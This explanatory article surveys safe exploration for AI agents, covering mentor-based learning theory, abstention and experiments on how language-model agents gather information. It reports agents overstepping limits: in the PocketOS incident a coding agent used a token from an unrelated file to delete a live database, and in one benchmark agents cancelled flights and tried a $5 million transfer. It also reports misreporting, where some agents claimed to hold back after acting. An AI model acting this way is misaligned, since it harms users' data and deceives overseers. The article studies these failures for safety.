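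To use that answer elsewhere, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

The mentor's action for one state is almost as safe in a nearby state as the right action there. For instance, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also suits a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two cases aren't similar, and a good description of the states should place them further apart. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the present state is from the ones it has asked about.

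The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It begins with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action in every round and then sees the correct answer. The algorithm makes few mistakes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too varied. To ask fewer questions, the agent asks in only a random fraction k/T of the T rounds and learns from those. Its expected number of mistakes over all T rounds is at most T/k times the limit for the original algorithm over k rounds.

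The next reduction makes the mistakes less harmful. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a state within a distance ε where it previously asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, it follows the prediction, and a mistake raises the probability of catastrophe by at most Lε. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

The last reduction extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and letting each act independently. An agent in Hell therefore has regret in every round that the mentor spends in Heaven. Part of the regret comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would, and the rest from being in worse states. Local generalization also applies to the effects of actions, so an agent that makes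 only a few small mistakes reaches much the same states as the mentor. Its total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on added catastrophe risk from the previous step.

If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With one dimension and T = 10⁸ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the probability of catastrophe, so together they add at most 0.01. Multiplying by T gives a regret of at most a million, or 1% of the highest possible reward. The agent asks roughly a million questions, so it acts alone in 99% of the rounds.

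This result depends heavily on the number of dimensions, because the agent has to ask about states throughout the space. With ten dimensions, the agent would ask in about 43% of 10⁸ rounds, and reducing that to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than proportional to the number of rounds when there are many dimensions, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could help. They also assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. In practice, this requires a program that always recognizes unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

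### Assuming the worst

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that give a reward of −30 in every round after an agent enters one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in 6.7% of its steps and earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Some dangers, though, don't resemble anything the agent or its mentor has seen.

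Mentee explores safely, but it may still destroy itself when it exploits if it wrongly rates an untested action as good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent lists possible worlds from most to least probable until they cover more than a share β of its posterior, then chooses the policy whose lowest value across those worlds is highest. In the irreversible two-option example with β = 0.95, the list contains both worlds. The unknown option yields 0 in the worse one, so the agent keeps the known option unless the mentor takes the unknown one on its behalf.

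The agent draws a possible world and a possible mentor from its beliefs. It asks the real mentor for help if the possible mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation.

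They also prove that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any particular event E, even if nobody has told it that E is bad. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the dogmatic prior, no observation can rule out μ_E until E happens. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the worlds the agent considers, so the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Having a mentor lets this pessimism protect the agent without preventing all learning.

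The probability that the agent breaks such a precedent is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the ratio of μ_E's prior probability to w. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.001, keeping this risk to 1% requires β = 0.999999. An initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w.

With this method, the mentor doesn't have to recognize a dangerous plan, as long as they would never carry it out themselves. But the agent is just as unlikely to do something unprecedented and good. The theorem also covers only events that are simple enough for the agent's models to detect, and nobody can compute the agent's policy except for very simple sets of worlds.

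In all three results in the table, the agent asks less and less often relative to the length of its task.

| Work | Worlds the agent may face | What the mentor must do | Standard for the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of finite MDPs | Avoid traps and sometimes take the best action | The best policy |
| Plaut and colleagues | MDPs with infinitely many states and local generalization | Follow a policy from a known class | The mentor, from the start |
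| Cohen and Hutter | Any countable list that includes the true world | Avoid the disasters in question | The mentor, from the agent's present situation |

### Declining to act

A mentor isn't always available, and supervising every deployed system may take too many people. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input, described by n numbers, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile at the origin, which represents a completely familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. It learns nothing when it abstains.

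An agent in this position provably has to be cautious. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × d, where d is the distance of the input from the origin, and very distant inputs are common enough that the average of d is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Many standard bandit algorithms begin this way, by trying every action once. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing doesn't help.

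They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose the task lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T. The reward for committing is either 1 − LT in every round or 1 in every round, and the agent can find out which only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment in the bad case loses 999, while never committing in the good case forgoes 1,000. If the two cases are equally likely, expected regret grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does. This is close to the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the agent can always choose a third option with zero reward.

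Their algorithm works when enough inputs are familiar. The agent always abstains if the input is more than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and records the average reward from committing in each one. It keeps committing in a cube until the average, plus a margin for error, is below zero, and then abstains there permanently. The regret is at most of the order of

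(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(d ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards.

For any fixed distribution of inputs, this bound grows more slowly than T, but the difference can take a very long time to appear. Ignoring constants, the first term falls below T after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about 10³⁹⁰ rounds in ten. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. If an input lies beyond distance d with probability 1/d, the agent still abstains about 7% of the time when T is a million.

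The algorithm limits harm but doesn't prevent it. Within the trusted region, the agent commits until it has evidence against doing so, and with L = 1 and a million rounds, one commitment can lose about 14. That loss is tolerable over so many rounds, unless it would end the task. The model doesn't include traps. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in it is unconditionally irreparable, because a long enough future makes up for any single loss.

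In every situation, the agent also needs a safe way to do nothing. A program that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image to someone else, but a surgical robot can't safely stop in the middle of an operation. In the irreversible two-option example, the known option is the safe default. An agent that always chooses it gets 120 and gives up the 8 it could have gained from a truthful answer, since it has no similar options to learn from.

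### Learning from smaller harms

People often learn about serious dangers from milder ones. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving food poisoning, and note that their model doesn't cover this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to raising a child, and suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, and they hope she will know which risks to avoid by the time she is on her own.

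An agent could learn of a danger without meeting it by training where all its errors are recoverable. But Plaut and colleagues expect that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after training. The agent can also learn about serious accidents from a mild one only if it can tell which serious accidents resemble it.

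## How language-model agents pay for information

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for example by running code, searching the web or changing files, and shows it the results. Gathering information this way takes time and money for computing, tries the user's patience, and may do irreversible damage. The agent's beliefs and its way of deciding both come from its training and the text in front of it. If it gathers too much or too little information, its beliefs or its way of deciding could be at fault.

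### Supplying the odds

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) separated the two by telling an agent the relevant probabilities and checking whether its decisions improved. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it acts.

In one version of the Pandora's box problem, one of three boxes holds a prize of 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check a box first. Each check multiplies the final reward by γ. In one case, the boxes had probabilities 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04 of holding the prize, and γ was 0.2. The agent should guess the likeliest box without checking, for an expected reward of 0.68, because it can get at most 0.2 after a check. The table gives the results for 100 problems with different probabilities and values of γ.

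| What the agent had | Matched the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Written reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| The optimal policy itself | 100% | 0.649 |

The agent needed both the probabilities and the ability to write out its reasoning. In the case above, when it had the probabilities but couldn't write out its reasoning, it checked the least likely box, then the most likely one, and guessed the third.

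The 23% is a poorer measure of the model's reasoning than it seems. An agent without the probabilities has to treat the boxes alike and can expect to earn at most about 0.50 over these values of γ. The model earned 0.476, so it lost far more from missing information than from bad reasoning. In the same case without the probabilities, it correctly concluded that guessing was better than checking, but it had no way to tell which box to guess.

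The match rates also depend on what counts as optimal. Ding and colleagues summarize the optimal rule as guessing if some box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise checking the likeliest box. This rule is exact for two boxes, but with three it can require a check when guessing immediately is better. For example, if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and γ = 0.5, guessing immediately is worth 0.4 and checking first is worth 0.35. Average rewards are therefore a safer comparison than match rates.

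### Estimating the odds

Outside such puzzles, nobody hands the agent the probabilities. Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them first, then puts the estimates in the agent's instructions.

One test used 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The agent could answer from memory or look up documents first, but looking them up multiplied its reward by a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. An agent that always looked things up was right 58% of the time. At γ = 0.5, the expected reward from searching is therefore 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29, so the agent should answer from memory only if it is more than 29% sure.

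Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Most of this gap must have been overconfidence, since the model answered only 23% of the questions correctly. Ding and colleagues compared its stated confidence with its accuracy on other questions and used the result to correct the stated confidence, which cut the average gap to 3 points.

| Method | Searched | Correct | Reward |
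|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without written reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with written reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| The same, with corrected probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The corrected probabilities made the agent's searching more sensitive to the price, but they added only 0.010 to its reward.

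In the other experiment, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its separator, its quotation mark or how many header lines to skip. It could test one of these features or run its code to see whether a guess worked, and either action reduced the reward. File names gave hints, such as "tsv" for a tab-separated file. A tiny separate network learned to predict the features from the file name and was right 67% of the time, which was about as accurate as possible because the formats were partly random. Depending on the task, running the code reduced the reward by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as a test did.

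| Method | Tests per task | Runs per task | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Model with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Reinforcement learning alone increased the reward, but the agent always tested before it ran any code, even when the penalty for a run was half that for a test. Its training data contained the same link between names and formats that the small network had learned. The agent that also received probabilities adapted to the penalties. It did significantly better than the first agent when the penalty for a run was no larger than that for a test. When the penalty for a run is larger, testing first is usually right, and the two agents did equally well. A fixed rule of running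 code first, based on the same probabilities, matched the adaptive agent except when the penalty for a run equaled that for four tests.

The method depends on good probabilities. When Ding and colleagues lowered the predictor's accuracy to 52%, the reward fell to 0.251, slightly below that of reinforcement learning without probabilities. When they made the predictor confidently wrong, the reward fell to 0.203, below that of the untrained model. These results cover one small model and two controlled tasks.

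### Stubborn choices

Bandit tasks test whether a model can form its own estimates and act on them. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets that might hold gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition and could see a list of all earlier results.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models nearly always began with planet X. At the least random setting, they then chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. Switching so rarely didn't reduce their rewards, because the planets were equally good. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models earned about 73 or 74 at their better settings, compared with 75 for always choosing X. But X was also their usual first choice,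 so the test doesn't show how they would do if the better planet weren't the one they tried first. They also had to reply with a single character, which left no room for reasoning.

Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the data and attribute the rigidity to slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice. The fitted determinism parameter was at the highest value they allowed. Even at that value, an agent that estimates one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 would choose the second about 22% of the time, far more often than the language models switched. The language models may simply tend to repeat their choices, a tendency the learning model leaves out.

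More randomness did not produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time and its total fell to 50.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs that partner was the less accurate one.

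Some of these errors were unavoidable, because even an agent that split the 50 rounds evenly between the partners would identify the better one only about 76% of the time. Staying with the worse partner throughout also loses only five correct answers on average. But the agents committed to one partner long before they had 50 rounds of evidence.

Telling agents to explore didn't solve the problem. Choi and colleagues also ran team tasks with seven models, in which each agent chose whom to consult. Agents told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose partners at random. An optimistic bandit rule did better with the same information about the candidates, so the agents in these tasks did poorly because of how they used that information.

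### Greedy habits from training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on bandits with five arms and 50 rounds. Some versions learned from reward, while others learned to imitate UCB, the optimistic upper-confidence-bound rule, either by copying its worked calculations or by earning a reward for each choice that matched UCB's. The table shows the larger model's results in 64 runs of 300 rounds.

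| Agent | Average reward | Chose the best arm | Runs without the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Highest average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

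Training made the model earn more but also made it more likely to abandon the best arm. The untrained model never abandoned it, but only because it kept choosing all the arms, including bad ones. The differences among the trained agents are small, since 9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three.

The trained agent that abandoned the most arms explained its choices with a slightly altered version of the UCB formula. For an arm tried N times by round t, UCB adds a bonus of 0.5√(ln t / N) to the arm's average reward. This bonus grows while the arm goes untried. In 98% of its explanations, the agent replaced ln t with ln(N + 1), which keeps the bonus constant until the agent tries the arm again. For an arm tried once, UCB's bonus rises from 0.99 at round 50 to 1.19 at round 300, while the agent's version, with the same 0.5 multiplier, stays at 0.42.

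Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward for imitation encouraged this change. Late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average, so an agent that picks that arm usually matches UCB. The habit may be rational, since training lasted only 50 rounds and a Bayes-optimal agent with few rounds ahead of it also gives up on some good arms. It becomes a fault when someone uses the agent for much longer tasks and cares about its worst runs.

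### Asking questions and using the answers

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Battleship to separate asking from deciding. A player tries to sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board with at most 40 shots and may also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 42 people. They scored targeting from 0 to 1, based on how many shots hit and how much of the fleet the player found.

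Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367, GPT-4o 0.450 and GPT-5 0.716. The two lower-scoring models used nearly all their questions, and 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have given them any new information. GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions each and rarely asked an uninformative one.

Grand and colleagues then added programs that drew possible boards consistent with the answers so far. The first program had the model propose up to ten questions and chose the one with the highest expected information gain. If an answer is wrong with probability ε, and a correct answer would be "yes" with probability p, the gain is

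H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with the given probability. The gain is highest when p is 1/2, and with ε = 0.1 it is then 0.531 bits. This almost eliminated useless questions but raised the weaker models' scores by less than 0.03.

The models did much better when programs also picked the shots and decided when to ask. The shooting program chose the square with the highest chance of a hit across the sampled boards. The other program allowed a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, exceeded the current chance. It would allow a question expected to raise the chance from 0.40 to 0.45, but not one expected to raise it only to 0.41. With all three programs, Llama scored 0.764 and GPT-4o scored 0.782. Llama also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons at about 1% of the cost.

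The weaker models struggled mainly to turn answers into accurate beliefs about the ships. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or shots, which suggests it already did something similar. The programs relied on a complete list of the game's rules, which most real tasks don't have.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also reach a sound judgment and then ignore it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that rated a source's results as useless but kept querying it. It also reports that when agents knew their limit, raising it from eight actions to 16 made them answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and make about twice as many calls to a failing source, with no more success. Permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop too early. On questions where the source recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55%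 of the time. No model on its own did as well as a stopping rule that the experimenters enforced.

Stronger models also ask too many questions. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) compares frontier models, the most capable available, with an exact planner on problems whose probabilities are known. Each question reduced the models' uncertainty, but they asked more questions than the planner did.

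Whether an agent explores too much or too little can depend on the task. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, the untrained agent that paid for all 14 inspections in one task explored too little in another, where it had to stock a shop. It bought stock before inspecting all eight products and then couldn't afford the one it wanted. After training, it inspected all eight before planning its purchases.

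Training can also directly teach an agent when to stop searching. *JET* (2026), a method for agents that answer questions about code, has the agent answer the question several times after each step of a recorded search. It finds the earliest step at which the answers are as good as they ever get, cuts the record there and trains the agent on the shorter version.

Some newer agents stop searching too soon. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can identify the item a person refers to in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 found the right item in 72% of 400 cases, while several other agents made little progress after a few searches. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened because the agent never found the item. Once they found it, they chose it 87% to 91% of the time.

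*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 250 questions about how language-model training runs would turn out. The models answered either immediately or after up to 20 turns of reading files and running code, in some cases with web search. The extra work cost 2 to 18 times as much as answering immediately. Opus 5's skill score rose by 0.09 with files and code and by 0.11 with search as well, but only on questions about fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score did not improve. The agents' research looked competent, but the study concludes that they lacked the results of earlier runs.

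### Restraint before acting

An agent that explores only where it can undo its mistakes should check more carefully, or ask a mentor, before it makes a permanent change. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair, while the other is nearly identical but contains a reason to refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

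| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 got both right in 52.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 33.0%. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting.

The models were no more careful when a task required changing something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that required a change and in 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. This is limited evidence about irreversible acts, because many changes, such as creating a file, are easy to undo, and the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

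Missing information explains few of the failures in tasks where the reason to stop emerged along the way. In 74% of these failures, the agent had already seen the reason in a tool's output and carried on. In other cases, agents acted before checking. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent claimed to have held back although it had acted or delivered what it should have withheld.

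Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used another language model to judge the replies. The difference between the top two models is well within the margin of error.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a set of credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, which hosted the data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the account.

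The volume held live data, and its backups disappeared from view along with it. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote that account before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later reported for Railway that the customer had all its data back. Railway had kept separate off-site disaster copies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane confirming the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive became involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not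 fully recover recent months of data, but that matches the situation before Railway found the copies. Full recovery is the better-supported account because both companies confirm it. The lasting harm was therefore a disruption of more than a day, not the loss of three months of data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an accusation and with access to the record of what had happened. It could have produced the same text whether it had held a false belief about the volume, never considered the risk, or considered the risk and ignored it. The deletion request and the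 token's excessive permissions are much better established.

Whatever the cause, checking would have been worthwhile. Suppose a reliable check takes one minute and a wrong deletion causes 30 hours of disruption, or 1,800 minutes. If a minute of checking counts the same as a minute of disruption, the agent should check unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the volume is safe to delete.

### Which actions can be undone

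Applying such a rule requires knowing how much harm a mistake would do. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes.

| Class | Effect on the world | Example | Cost of changing course later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file | Usually small |
| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee | Always above zero |
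| Irreversible | No affordable remedy exists | Deleting the only copy of some data | No full remedy |

Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner can't reduce the last two costs once the agent has acted. The planner can only postpone actions that incur them, or someone can redesign the tools, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could reverse them, but deletion requests sent directly by programs took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those requests, which moved the same action from one class to another.

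*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact recovery. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent's side must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition because only Railway could restore the data. In the paper's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes someone else had made since the copy was saved.

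They rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of these, 333 only read information, while 115 fell into the most serious class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same.

Requiring an agent to ask a person before every risky action can lead to frequent requests, even in harmless runs. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Saving a copy of a file before changing it can make approval unnecessary, but would have eliminated only one of these requests.
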